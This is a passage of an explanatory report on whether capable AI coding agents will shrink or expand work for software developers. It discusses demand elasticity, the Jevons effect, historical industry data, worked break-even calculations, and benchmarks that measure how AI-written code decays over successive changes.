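# Two Scenarios for Software Work Under Very Capable AI: Falling or Rising Demand

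## The two scenarios and the terms they use

Software is the instructions that a computer carries out. A developer is a person whose paid job is mainly to design, write, check or maintain it. For most of the history of computing, programs were expensive because skilled people had to write them by hand. AI systems now write much of that code. The most capable of them work as coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. Their spread raises an old economic question for software, which is whether the world needs more or fewer people to make something when it becomes far cheaper to make.

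In the falling-demand scenario, AI handles the design of software as well as the code, so demand falls for separately made software, or for the people who make it. In the rising-demand scenario, AI makes code cheap but someone must still think about design, so people want more software and there is more design work to do. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI coding tools, gave numbers for both outcomes in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026). Either developers learn to live on a tenth of their incomes, or demand for custom software rises tenfold and their skills become more valuable. He expected to know which within three years.

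Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from two loose words, "design" and "demand".

### Coding and architecture

Coding is turning a settled design into working program text. Software architecture is the set of decisions about a program's parts, data and connections that are hard to change later. Developers have long argued over the wording of this definition. In *Software Architecture Guide*, the software author Martin Fowler credits his view to Ralph Johnson, who called architecture the decisions you wish you could get right early in a project. *Fowler on Architecture* (Brodwall, 2003) reproduces Fowler's explanation that people wish this because they perceive those decisions as hard to change. *The Software Architect's Role in the Digital Age* (Hohpe, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2016) likewise describes the architect's traditional task as making "decisions that are costly to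 change".

Suppose a booking program for one clinic stores patients, doctors and appointments. It doesn't record which clinic an appointment belongs to, because there is only one. Two years later, the owner wants the program to serve twenty clinics. Microsoft's *Multitenant SaaS database tenancy patterns*, a guide for companies that rent out software, describes the main options. Each customer can have a separate database, or many customers can share one in which an identifier shows which customer each record belongs to.

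With separate databases, the old code needs almost no changes, because the owner can install the program twenty times. Each clinic's records stay apart, and restoring one clinic's data after a mistake doesn't affect the others. But someone must maintain twenty installations, and Microsoft rates this arrangement as having the highest database costs. A doctor who works at two of the clinics must also be entered twice, and neither copy of the program has access to the other's calendar.

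A shared database costs less per clinic, but every request for data must now be limited to the right clinic. One forgotten limit lets a receptionist in one town read the records of patients in another. How hard the limits are to add depends on how the program was structured in its first weeks. If all requests for data pass through one part of the program, a developer can add the limit there. Bezemer's *Performance Optimization of Multi-Tenant Software Systems* (2014) reports converting a research prototype from one customer to many in under 100 lines of code, and attributes the ease to the prototype's layered structure. If the requests are instead scattered across 300 places, the developer must edit every one, and a mistake in any of them could leak data. The easiest precaution would have been to include a customer identifier in the database from the start, before it was needed. Microsoft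 describes a hybrid arrangement of this kind, in which the owner can move a customer between shared and separate databases at any time.

The clinic would not have noticed any of this, because the well-built and badly built programs look the same on the screen. Fowler writes that users do not immediately perceive a program's architecture, but that poor architecture makes new features arrive more slowly and with more defects. Experienced developers think the benefits of good architecture outweigh the effort within weeks, though Fowler concedes that nobody can measure this objectively.

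Because this definition depends on how hard something is to change, the line between architecture and coding moves when changes get easier. If a coding agent can safely edit 300 scattered requests in an afternoon, what used to count as architecture becomes coding again. Something like this may already be happening. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models helped its engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Other obstacles don't shrink so easily. Twenty clinics have live patient records, trained staff and contracts based on the old arrangement, and editing the code doesn't change them.

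### Four meanings of demand

"Demand for software" can mean the quantity of software people want, the money they spend on it, their demand for programs that last, or the demand for developers' labour. These can move in different directions, as a hypothetical market shows. Suppose the firms in one region buy 100 programs a year at $10,000 each and keep all of them for years. Twenty developers each make five of these programs a year. AI then lets each developer make fifty, and the price falls to $1,000. The firms now buy 500 programs a year, but 400 of these are throwaway, such as a script that someone uses to merge two price lists and deletes the same evening.

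| What "demand" means | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of software wanted | 100 programs | 500 programs |
| Spending on software | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Demand for lasting programs | 100 programs | 100 programs |
| Demand for developers' labour | 20 developers | 10 developers |

One observer could truthfully report that demand in this market rose fivefold, and another that it halved.

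Companies also switch between these meanings of demand. In May 2026 GitLab, which sells a platform for developers, announced a workforce reduction and said in the same statement that AI "multiplies demand for software". Its evidence was that customers who had paid tens of dollars per user per month were now paying hundreds, which only shows higher spending on developers' tools. Willison, who shares GitLab's hope, advised considerable skepticism about the claim because the company's business depends on growth in software engineering.

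A lower price does not by itself reduce the quantity wanted. A clinic that would have bought a booking program at $10,000 still wants one at $1,000, and clinics that could not afford one before may now buy it. For the quantity to fall, something has to replace software. For example, an AI system might answer the clinic's telephone and keep the appointments itself, so the clinic would not need a separate booking program.

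Demand for labour can fall without any such substitute. It falls whenever productivity, the amount of software produced per developer, grows faster than the quantity of software wanted, as it did in the invented market. It also falls if people outside software development start making their own software. In *Jevons Inversion*, the blogger davidsj uses this second possibility to argue against the optimists, who assume that the same people will go on doing the work. Demand for developers can therefore fall much more easily than demand for software.

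### Elasticity and the Jevons effect

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises for each one percent fall in price. Quantity demanded means how much people want to buy at a given price, not how much they spend. When elasticity is above 1, demand is elastic, and a price cut raises total spending. When it is below 1, demand is inelastic, and after a price cut people buy more but spend less overall.

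The definition is reliable only for small changes. In the invented market, the price fell by 90 percent and the quantity rose by 400 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests an elasticity above 4, which would be very elastic, yet spending halved. Calculating the same change in steps of one percent gives an elasticity of about 0.7. A quicker way to tell whether demand is elastic is to check whether total spending rose when the price fell.

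The Jevons effect is a rise in the total use of a resource because it has become cheaper or more efficient to use. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons. According to Jim Rutt's *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, Jevons noticed in 1865 that British steam engines were burning less coal for each unit of work while the country's coal consumption soared, as people found more uses for the cheaper power.

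People who apply this to software often fail to separate the input from the output. For Jevons, the input was coal and the output was the engine's work. In software, the input is developers' time and the output is programs. People wanting more programs when programs get cheaper is hardly a paradox. The Jevons effect holds for developers' time only if the quantity of software grows by more than productivity does. If prices fall in proportion to the labour each program needs, this requires an elasticity of demand above 1.

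Rutt, who has spent most of his career building software companies, thinks the extra demand will be enormous. His example is a manufacturer with fifty employees that runs its shop floor on spreadsheets and plans production on a whiteboard. At a tenth of today's cost, a program that reads data from the firm's machines and tracks its scrap rates would be worth building. Rutt adds that software, unlike coal, creates demand for more of itself, since a customer database soon needs reports, backups and a mobile version. He says the weakest point in his case is that the manufacturer may have nobody who can specify what the program should do or deal with it when it breaks, and a lower price would then help less than the savings alone would imply.

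### Beck's two answers and O'Reilly's history

In September 2025 the programmer Kent Beck published *Programming Deflation*, an essay on whether cheaper programming will lead to fewer programmers or more. Beck writes that economics gives two contradictory answers. The substitution effect implies fewer programmers because machines replace human labour, while the Jevons effect implies more because a cheaper good becomes worth using in more places. Beck wonders whether both can be right, and in a sense they can, since substitution reduces the hours that go into each program and the Jevons effect increases the number of programs. The total hours of programming work depend on which change is larger.

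Beck also raises the possibility, which most versions of the debate leave out, that buyers will wait because they expect programs to be cheaper next year. The same pattern occurs in deflation, when people put off spending because they expect lower prices, and the delay makes prices fall further. Beck doubts that the effect will be as strong in software, since trying an idea now costs so little that people often experiment rather than wait. Still, a year in which clinics delay buying could look like the falling-demand scenario even if they place the orders later.

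Beck doesn't predict which scenario will occur, and instead considers which skills would be useful in either. Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, does make a prediction, based on the history of programming. The first programmers connected physical circuits for each calculation. Their successors flipped switches to enter instructions one bit at a time, until assembly language let them write instructions in something closer to words. Compiled languages such as Fortran and COBOL then meant that most programmers no longer had to write assembly. Windows supplied the low-level code for printers and disks, which every computer maker had once needed engineers to write, and web tools later let people with no training put up a website. Each step ended programming as its practitioners knew it, but the number of programmers grew each time. O'Reilly attributes this growth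 to elasticity, meaning that as software became easier to create, its price fell and developers could build things that more people were willing to pay for.

O'Reilly extends the pattern by calculating that if AI makes programmers ten times as productive, but the opportunities for programming to make a difference grow twentyfold, the world will need twice as many programmers. The twentyfold growth is a supposition that nobody has measured. With Willison's tenfold rise in demand instead, the number of programmers would stay the same. Drawing on the economic historian James Bessen's work on textile mills, O'Reilly also accepts that automation often raises employment while people still want more of the product, but that employment begins to fall once that demand is satisfied. O'Reilly thinks programming is far from that point.

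Osmani (2025), in *The Efficiency Paradox*, tells a similar history of languages, frameworks and cloud services, but concludes only that people wrote far more software each time writing it became easier. O'Reilly's conclusion is about jobs, so it also depends on the premise that producing more software will still require people. Each earlier step took over a layer of coding and left people to decide what to build and how its parts should fit together. The record is therefore good evidence for what happens when coding gets easier, but it provides little evidence about a technology that also does the designing, because no earlier one did. O'Reilly replies that even the best imaginable AI agents will not solve complex coordination problems without human direction, but this is the point in dispute.

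### What AI does in software work in December 2026

AI's share of the coding is large and has grown quickly. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, up from 17 percent in March. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program that others can review before accepting it.) Google said in April that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then had to approve. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares that figure with a survey by Sonar, whose respondents put the average share at 42 percent for 2025, and notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

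Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but the gain did not fully carry through to the firms' output or employment. With AI agents, the cause was a bottleneck in code review. A bottleneck is a stage of production that limits total output however fast the other stages become. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

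The best-known measure for whole jobs is the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) assembled 240 real freelance projects, each with its written brief, its input files and the work that a professional had delivered. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5 percent. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 stood at 16.1 percent with help from a second agent, which checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repair, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent. The results table on Anthropic's product page for the model,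 *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives 21.3 percent for the company's Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, but it is only indirect evidence about software design. The index covers 23 kinds of work, including animation and the architecture of buildings. It leaves out back-end development (the code that runs on servers and handles stored data) because evaluators cannot easily judge it in a web browser. It also leaves out projects that need contact with other people. Every brief gives enough information to finish the job, so an agent starts from a specification (a statement of what the result must do) that somebody else has already worked out. The clinic's unasked question about nineteen future customers falls outside the test for all of these reasons.

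Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 has "strong architectural judgment" and can run loosely defined engineering work for days. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

### The questions that decide between the scenarios

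1. For a given rise in productivity and a given elasticity, how many developers does cheaper production leave in work?
2. Can AI design software as well as write it, including the decisions whose cost appears only years later?
3. When AI writes all the code, what do people still have to decide, and does deciding it take a developer?
4. Is cheaper code becoming more software that people use, or is it piling up in front of bottlenecks such as review?
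5. Will AI come to do the job itself, so that nobody needs a separate program for it?
6. What has happened so far to the number of developers in work, and how much of the change is due to AI?
7. What is skill in software worth if demand falls, and what is it worth if demand rises?

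## Calculating how many developers cheaper production leaves in work

In the hypothetical market, productivity rose tenfold but firms bought only five times as many programs, so half of the developers lost their work. If the firms had bought twenty times as many with the same rise in productivity, the number of developers would have doubled. The difference comes entirely from how strongly buyers respond to a lower price.

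### The basic rule

Suppose productivity rises by a factor of g, so that a developer who used to make five programs a year now makes 5g. If developers' pay stays the same and competition keeps prices close to costs, a program now sells for 1/g of its old price. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, and assume for now that it is the same at every price. Each one percent cut in price then raises the quantity demanded by about e percent. These increases compound, so the whole price fall raises the quantity by a factor of g^e. But each program takes only 1/g of the work it used to, so the number of developers changes by a factor of g^e / g = g^(e−1).

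| Rise in productivity (g) | Elasticity (e) | Software made | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times |
| 2 times | 1 | 2 times | 1 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 10 times | 1 | 10 times | 1 times |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen derives the same rule for small changes. A one percent rise in productivity changes employment by e − 1 percent, where e is the elasticity. Faster productivity growth makes the change in jobs larger, but whether jobs rise or fall depends only on whether e is above or below 1.

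The rule also makes forecasts stated in different ways comparable. If productivity rises tenfold, O'Reilly's twentyfold growth in opportunities implies an elasticity of 1.3, and Willison's tenfold rise in demand implies an elasticity of exactly 1. Newport, who writes about technology and work, describes the common fear that if one programmer can do the work of five, companies will fire 80 percent of their programmers. That would happen if elasticity were zero, meaning that nobody wants more software at a fifth of the price. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of programmers would fall by 55 percent, and with 1.5 it would more than double.

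These figures assume that pay doesn't change. In a real labour market some of the adjustment would probably come through pay, with developers earning less when demand for their work falls and more when it rises.

### What changes when AI also does the architecture

The basic rule treats all of a developer's work as one task that becomes faster. The two scenarios differ in which parts of the work AI takes over, so the calculation has to separate those parts. Suppose a program costs 100, all of it pay for human work, with 80 for coding and 20 for architecture.

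In the rising-demand scenario, AI does the coding for 5 and people still do the architecture for 20, so the price of a program falls from 100 to 25. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers want 4^1.5 = 8 times as many programs. Each program needs a fifth as much human work as before, so total human work rises to 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers want only twice as many programs, and total human work falls to 0.4 times its old level.

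In the falling-demand scenario, AI also does the architecture, at a cost of 1. The only human work left is saying what the program is for, which costs another 1. The price is now 7.

| What AI does | Price | Human work per program | Elasticity | Software made | Total human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25 | 20 | 0.5 | 2 times | 0.4 times |
| Coding | 25 | 20 | 1.5 | 8 times | 1.6 times |
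| Coding and architecture | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.8 times | 0.04 times |
| Coding and architecture | 7 | 1 | 1.5 | 54 times | 0.54 times |

If AI also does the architecture and the elasticity stays at 1.5, people want far more software, but making all of it takes about half as much human work as at the start. Even this may overstate the work left for developers, since someone who isn't a developer, such as a clinic's owner, can say what a booking program is for.

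The break-even elasticity is the one at which total human work stays the same. Let h be the human work left in each program and p the new price, both as shares of the old cost. Total human work changes by a factor of h × (1/p)^e. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for e gives

break-even elasticity = ln(1/h) / ln(1/p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. When AI does only the coding, h is 0.2 and p is 0.25, and the break-even elasticity is 1.16. When it does the architecture too, h is 0.01 and p is 0.07, and the break-even elasticity is 1.73. An economist who measured an elasticity of 1.5 would rightly call demand elastic, but that would be enough to preserve human work only in the first case.

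The break-even elasticity is above 1 because part of the price now pays for AI. In the second case, human work per program falls to a hundredth of its old level, but the price falls only to about a fourteenth, so demand grows less than it would if the price fell as far as the work did. If AI were free, the price would cover only people's pay, and the break-even would be 1 in both cases. For a given division of labour between people and AI, cheaper AI therefore benefits the people who still help make software. With free AI and an elasticity of 1.5, a program in the second case would cost 1, buyers would want a thousand times as many, and human work would rise tenfold.

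But AI does cost something, and as long as it does, the break-even grows without limit as the human share approaches zero. The price can never fall below AI's cost, so the quantity of software stops growing while the human work in each program keeps shrinking. If AI's cost stays at 6 and human work shrinks from 1 to 0.1 per program, the break-even rises to about 2.5. At 0.01, it is about 3.3.

If AI's bill stays at 6 and the elasticity at 1.5, total human work falls below its old level only when AI has taken over roughly seven eighths of the architecture, leaving people less than about 2.5 of the original 20 units. If people still do 12 units, total human work is 1.57 times what it was, and if they do 5, it is still 1.37 times. Below 2.5 units, it falls quickly. An AI system that did half of the architecture could therefore produce job figures that look like the rising-demand scenario, but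 those figures would be weak evidence of what would happen if AI did nearly all of the architecture.

Employers' incentives are another reason to expect a sudden change. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a job with twenty tasks. Spending $10 million to automate one of them gains the firm relatively little if the worker must stay to do the other nineteen, but it saves the whole salary if that task is the last one that still needs a person. A reader who commented on the essay concluded that office workers will become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable.

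*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states that cheaper work expands an occupation if demand for what it produces is elastic and if employers cannot easily replace its workers with technology. Economists measure how easily employers can do this with a separate number, the elasticity of substitution. People who cite the Jevons effect usually argue for the first condition, but the worked example shows how much employment depends on the second.

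The kind of work people do also changes greatly, which the total doesn't show. When AI takes only the coding, paid human work on architecture rises eightfold and paid human coding disappears. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) concludes that a person who gets better at a task spends more time on it if it can substitute for the other tasks in the job, but less if the job needs a certain amount of every task, as a program needs both code and a design. A developer with a good coding agent would thus spend most of the day on architecture, if architecture still needed a person.

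A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. It models a labour market in which firms can fill positions with people or AI workers. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, and by 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8. AI does about a third of the work in every case, but at higher elasticities firms grow enough to put AI into new positions instead of using it to replace people in existing ones. At 1.5, reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost jobs than dismissals do. The simulation doesn't estimate the elasticity of demand for software, but it gives a second reason not to assume that every value above 1 is safe.

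### The price that buyers respond to

In both cases of the worked example, the buyer pays only what the program costs to make, which is rarely true in practice. A clinic that buys a booking program must also move its patients' records into it and train its staff. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which is about using AI to evaluate work, argues that what matters is the total cost of a usable result, not the price of running the AI.

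Suppose the clinic's own costs stay at 50. When AI does the coding, the clinic's total cost falls from 150 to 75, a drop of half instead of three quarters. With an elasticity of 1.5 applied to the total, clinics want 2.8 times as many programs. Developers' work on them falls to 0.57 of its old level, whereas in the simpler calculation it rose to 1.6 times that level. The clinic's own costs alone turn the gain for developers into a loss, since AI still does none of the architecture in this example.

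A seller with little competition can have the same effect. If a program costs 25 to make and the seller charges 50, the price has again only halved. The rising-demand scenario therefore creates jobs only if sellers pass on the savings and buyers' other costs are small or also fall.

### Cloth, steel and cars

All of these calculations use one elasticity for the whole fall in price, but history gives good reason to doubt that elasticity stays constant. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, assembled up to two centuries of data on the American cotton textile, steel and car industries. In each industry, employment grew for decades and later fell, though machines were reducing the labour needed for each unit in both periods.

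During the nineteenth century, the amount of cotton cloth a worker could make in an hour rose nearly thirtyfold. Consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. By the rule above, these figures correspond to an elasticity of roughly 1.35, though consumption also rose for reasons other than price, such as higher incomes. The same industry shrank in the twentieth century. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Employment in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the same period. Foreign competition caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

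In cloth and steel, Bessen finds similar rates of productivity growth in the periods when employment rose and when it fell, so faster improvement in machines does not explain the shift. The difference was in how buyers responded to lower prices. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, and people on farms made much of their cloth by hand. As cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set, and then a third. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets and few uses for more cloth, even though it kept getting cheaper.

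Bessen turns this into a model by ranking the uses of a product by their value. The idea comes from Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that when stone gets cheaper, people buy it for new purposes, such as paving roads or replacing brick. A person's first set of clothes is worth a great deal to them, and a pair of curtains much less. People buy cloth for every use worth more to them than its price. When cloth is expensive, they buy it for only the few most valuable uses, and many other uses are worth slightly less than the price. A small price cut then adds many purchases relative to the few they already make. When cloth is cheap, demand is close to what is called saturation, where people already buy cloth for nearly every use they have and a further price cut adds almost nothing.

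Let F(p) be the share of possible uses worth less than the price p. The quantity demanded, as a share of the most that people would ever want, is 1 − F(p). If f(p) is the density of uses valued at p, the elasticity is p × f(p) / (1 − F(p)). Bessen proves that for four common distributions of value (normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform), elasticity is greater than 1 above a certain price and less than 1 below it. An industry that starts above that price and keeps getting more productive will first add jobs and then lose them.

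The model fits the consumption data closely with a lognormal distribution, in which most uses have modest value and a few have very high value. Bessen's chapter gives these rough estimates for the beginning and end of each series. The last two columns apply the basic rule to these estimates, using each industry's average productivity growth over the whole period.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Productivity growth per year | Jobs per head of population, early | Jobs per head of population, late |
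|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9% | +3.3% a year | −2.8% a year |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4% | +6.0% a year | −2.0% a year |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4% | +8.1% a year | −1.2% a year |

The annual job figures are only illustrative, because productivity didn't grow at exactly its average rate at both ends of the period. But they show how a steady rate of improvement can first create jobs and then remove them. An observer in 1850 who extrapolated from the cotton industry's past would have expected employment to keep rising.

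In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen tests the basic rule's assumption that elasticity is constant and rejects it for all three industries. Bessen also tests whether prices fell in step with productivity. To allow for changes in pay, Bessen compares productivity with wages divided by price, and finds a correlation of 0.98 for textiles and 0.88 for steel. So in these industries the rule was right about prices and wrong only in treating elasticity as constant.

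The evidence also has weaknesses. The elasticities come from a curve fitted to each series, and these estimates lie at the ends of the curves, where fits tend to be least reliable. Bessen counts yards, tons and vehicles without adjusting for quality. The data are usable only until 1995 for cloth and 1982 for steel, because after that Americans imported so many finished clothes and machines that the figures no longer captured how much cloth and steel they consumed. Perhaps most importantly, these were leading industries, which Bessen notes are by definition the ones that grew rapidly. The sample therefore leaves out trades in which demand was never elastic and jobs fell from the start.

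### The worked example with falling elasticity

Bessen's model makes it possible to redo the worked example without assuming a constant elasticity. In the new version, the elasticity is still 1.5 when a program costs 100, but it falls as the price falls. How fast it falls depends on how widely the uses of software differ in value.

With an exponential distribution, elasticity is proportional to price, so it falls from 1.5 to about 0.4 when the price drops to 25. With a lognormal distribution, elasticity can fall much more slowly. The table uses a wide lognormal distribution, in which a use one standard deviation above the median is worth about seven times as much as the median use.

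| How elasticity behaves | AI does coding: software | AI does coding: human work | AI also does architecture: software | AI also does architecture: human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.5 | 8 times | 1.6 times | 54 times | 0.54 times |
| Falls slowly (wide lognormal) | 6.4 times | 1.3 times | 24 times | 0.24 times |
| Falls quickly (exponential) | 3.1 times | 0.6 times | 4 times | 0.04 times |

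If elasticity falls quickly, human work declines even when people keep all of the architecture. Keeping the amount of human work steady would require an elasticity of about 2.1 at the original price, rather than 1.16, or about 5 if AI took over the architecture too. An elasticity measured from a small price change today is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a large one. The range of uses people still have for software matters as much as the elasticity at today's price.

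### How far factory goods are a guide to software

Software probably has a wider range of uses than cloth, since most people want roughly the same things from cloth, while a manufacturer with fifty employees, a clinic and a choir want quite different programs. Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs among people with diverse uses for it, and Rutt's manufacturer with a whiteboard is an example of such a need. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) adds the many individual or temporary purposes for which a program used to cost more than it was worth. If there are very many of these, elasticity will fall slowly, as in the middle row of the table. The list of possible uses is fixed in the model, but Bessen acknowledges that new technology can change it, and that past forecasts of technological unemployment consistently missed major new sources of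 demand.

Software is also used to make more software, which is hardly true of cloth. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models developers as combining their own labour with existing programs. Better and more varied software makes the next program cheaper to produce, and the larger the role of existing software in production, the more a gain in productivity reduces costs. Prices could therefore fall further than the first savings would suggest. This effect doesn't by itself keep people in work, however. The model assumes that humans remain essential because they design the architecture, and the two scenarios differ on whether they will.

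The factory record is less encouraging for software because programs can be copied. A million people can use copies of one program, whereas every shirt needs its own cloth, so people can use much more software without anyone writing much more of it. Where an existing program serves a need well, making a new one cheaper to write may add no work.

Demand for digital products can also saturate, as it did for cloth. *The Transformation of Broadband Demand* (2025) describes how people became less sensitive to the price of telecommunications as these turned from a luxury into a necessity, and cites research that found a similar decline for information goods. Estimates of the price elasticity of broadband demand in European countries between 2007 and 2012 ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, well below 1. However, a household needs only one broadband subscription, so demand for broadband may saturate sooner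 than demand for software.

Speed is another difference. At 2.9 percent a year, the cotton industry needed about fifty years to become four times as productive, a gain that matches the price change in the first case of the worked example. Buyers had two generations to find uses for cheaper cloth, and workers had as long to move. If software prices fall that far in a few years, developers could lose work before buyers find uses for cheaper software, even if demand is elastic in the long run. The industry's growth phase could also be much shorter. Bessen expected elasticities to change little over ten or twenty years, except in markets where AI cuts costs rapidly.

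The biggest difference is in what the machines left for people to do. Bessen's model assumes that technology makes workers more productive but that output still needs workers. The historical record made this a reasonable assumption. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. Others vanished because people stopped wanting the service, or because a different technology made it obsolete, as happened to telegraph operators. But Bessen also writes that if a technology completely replaces the people in an occupation, demand for the product no longer affects their employment. The break-even elasticity approaches this limit as human work per program nears zero. The histories of cloth, steel and cars are therefore a useful guide if people keep doing the architecture, but of little use if AI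 takes it over.

### Two mistakes about the Jevons effect

Whether cheaper software leads to more total work depends on how buyers respond, what they can use instead, what other costs they have, and which activity one measures. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* gives these reasons for not treating the Jevons effect as a law, as many people do. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* likewise treats the effect as a useful way of thinking about software, and leaves it as an empirical question whether demand will grow by more than costs fall. Fortune (2026) similarly asks whether there is a large unmet demand for cheaper legal memos and financial models, or whether most of the people who want them already have them.

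The opposite mistake is to assume that demand is fixed. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers still want only ten a day, the firm dismisses nine workers. People who expect every gain in productivity to destroy jobs assume that demand for every product is fixed in this way. The history of cotton shows that this assumption can be badly wrong for a long time.

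More demand for software does not necessarily mean more demand for developers. Raymond and Dillon (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that the effect on hiring depends on whether production grows faster than productivity. Fortune gives the example of accounting software, which eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew.

Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects the same in software, for three reasons. Companies lack good ideas rather than developers, which in this report's terms means their demand is not very elastic. Productivity is also growing faster than the demand for developers' work, so one freelancer now does what several used to do. And much of the new software will come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who have never employed a developer and never will. Schmidt offers these as judgements, without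 measurements, and Rutt's manufacturer gives reason to doubt the first, since the firm knows what it is missing.

The third reason, which is also davidsj's objection, is the hardest for optimists to answer because it can hold no matter how elastic demand is. In the first case of the worked example, with a constant elasticity of 1.5, human work rises to 1.6 times its old level. That figure includes work by people who are not developers, such as the restaurant owner. If they make more than three eighths of all programs by themselves, paid developers have less work than before, even though the world has eight times as much new software.

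## Testing whether AI can design software as well as write it

In the worked example, people kept far more work when AI did only the coding than when it also did the architecture. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can do both, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems.

Most coding benchmarks can't show whether AI can design software. They test whether an agent can make one working change to an existing program. People have already chosen the program's structure, and the agent doesn't have to make a second change, which could show whether the first one made the program harder to modify.

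### What a fair test needs

Architecture consists of decisions that are hard to change later, so a test of it has to include later changes to the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for such a test. The agent must choose the structure itself, so the task can describe only the program's external behavior. The tests must stay hidden, because they can reveal how the program should be built. Finally, the agent must build each new version on its own earlier code.

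The clinic's booking program shows why these conditions matter. If the instructions mention a customer identifier, including one is not evidence of foresight. If the agent can read a test involving twenty clinics, it can infer that the business will grow. And if the agent receives a tidy, human-written program before each new request, it never has to deal with the consequences of having left the identifier out. Orlanski and colleagues find this last fault in benchmarks that take their tasks from the history of real projects, where each task starts from code that people wrote.

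### SlopCodeBench

Their own benchmark is named after "slop", a colloquial word for low-quality code in large volumes. The researchers wrote its 36 programming problems by hand and divided each into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the folder as it left it, but no record of its earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code alone how the program fits together.

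In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching through program code. The first version has to find exact words and text patterns in Python files. The second must also search JavaScript and C++. The third must recognise the structure of code, so that one search can find every use of a command whatever values it contains. The fourth adds more precise ways of selecting code and automatic repairs, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds its first version around Python has to redo much of it for the second version and again for the fifth, while an agent that keeps the code for each language separate can add a part for each new one. The first specification hints at more languages only indirectly, by letting each search rule list its languages and requiring each result to name one, although "python" is the only value allowed in both places.

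On the strict measure, a checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 14.8 percent of the checkpoints, the most of the 15 models in the paper, and no model solved a whole problem.

That score is weaker evidence about design than it looks. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification states or shows, at 66.8 percent of checkpoints. It passed all of the new tests, excluding those from earlier checkpoints, at only 28.1 percent. Many of its failures therefore involved error handling and unusual cases that it had to infer, which an agent can miss even in a well-structured program. The researchers also discarded draft problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt, which partly explains the low scores.

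### Measuring how code decays

To examine structure separately from correctness, Orlanski and colleagues calculate two numbers after each checkpoint. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions that are already complicated. (A function is a named block of code that other parts of the program can call on.) The calculation uses cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a function, which goes up with every branch or loop. Each function has a mass:

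mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is then

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions that each have a complexity of 2 and 25 lines. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 200/300 = 0.67. The agent now has to add a feature. If it adds the new code to the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.78. If it writes three new functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, erosion falls to 0.56. The program may behave the same way in both cases.

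Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

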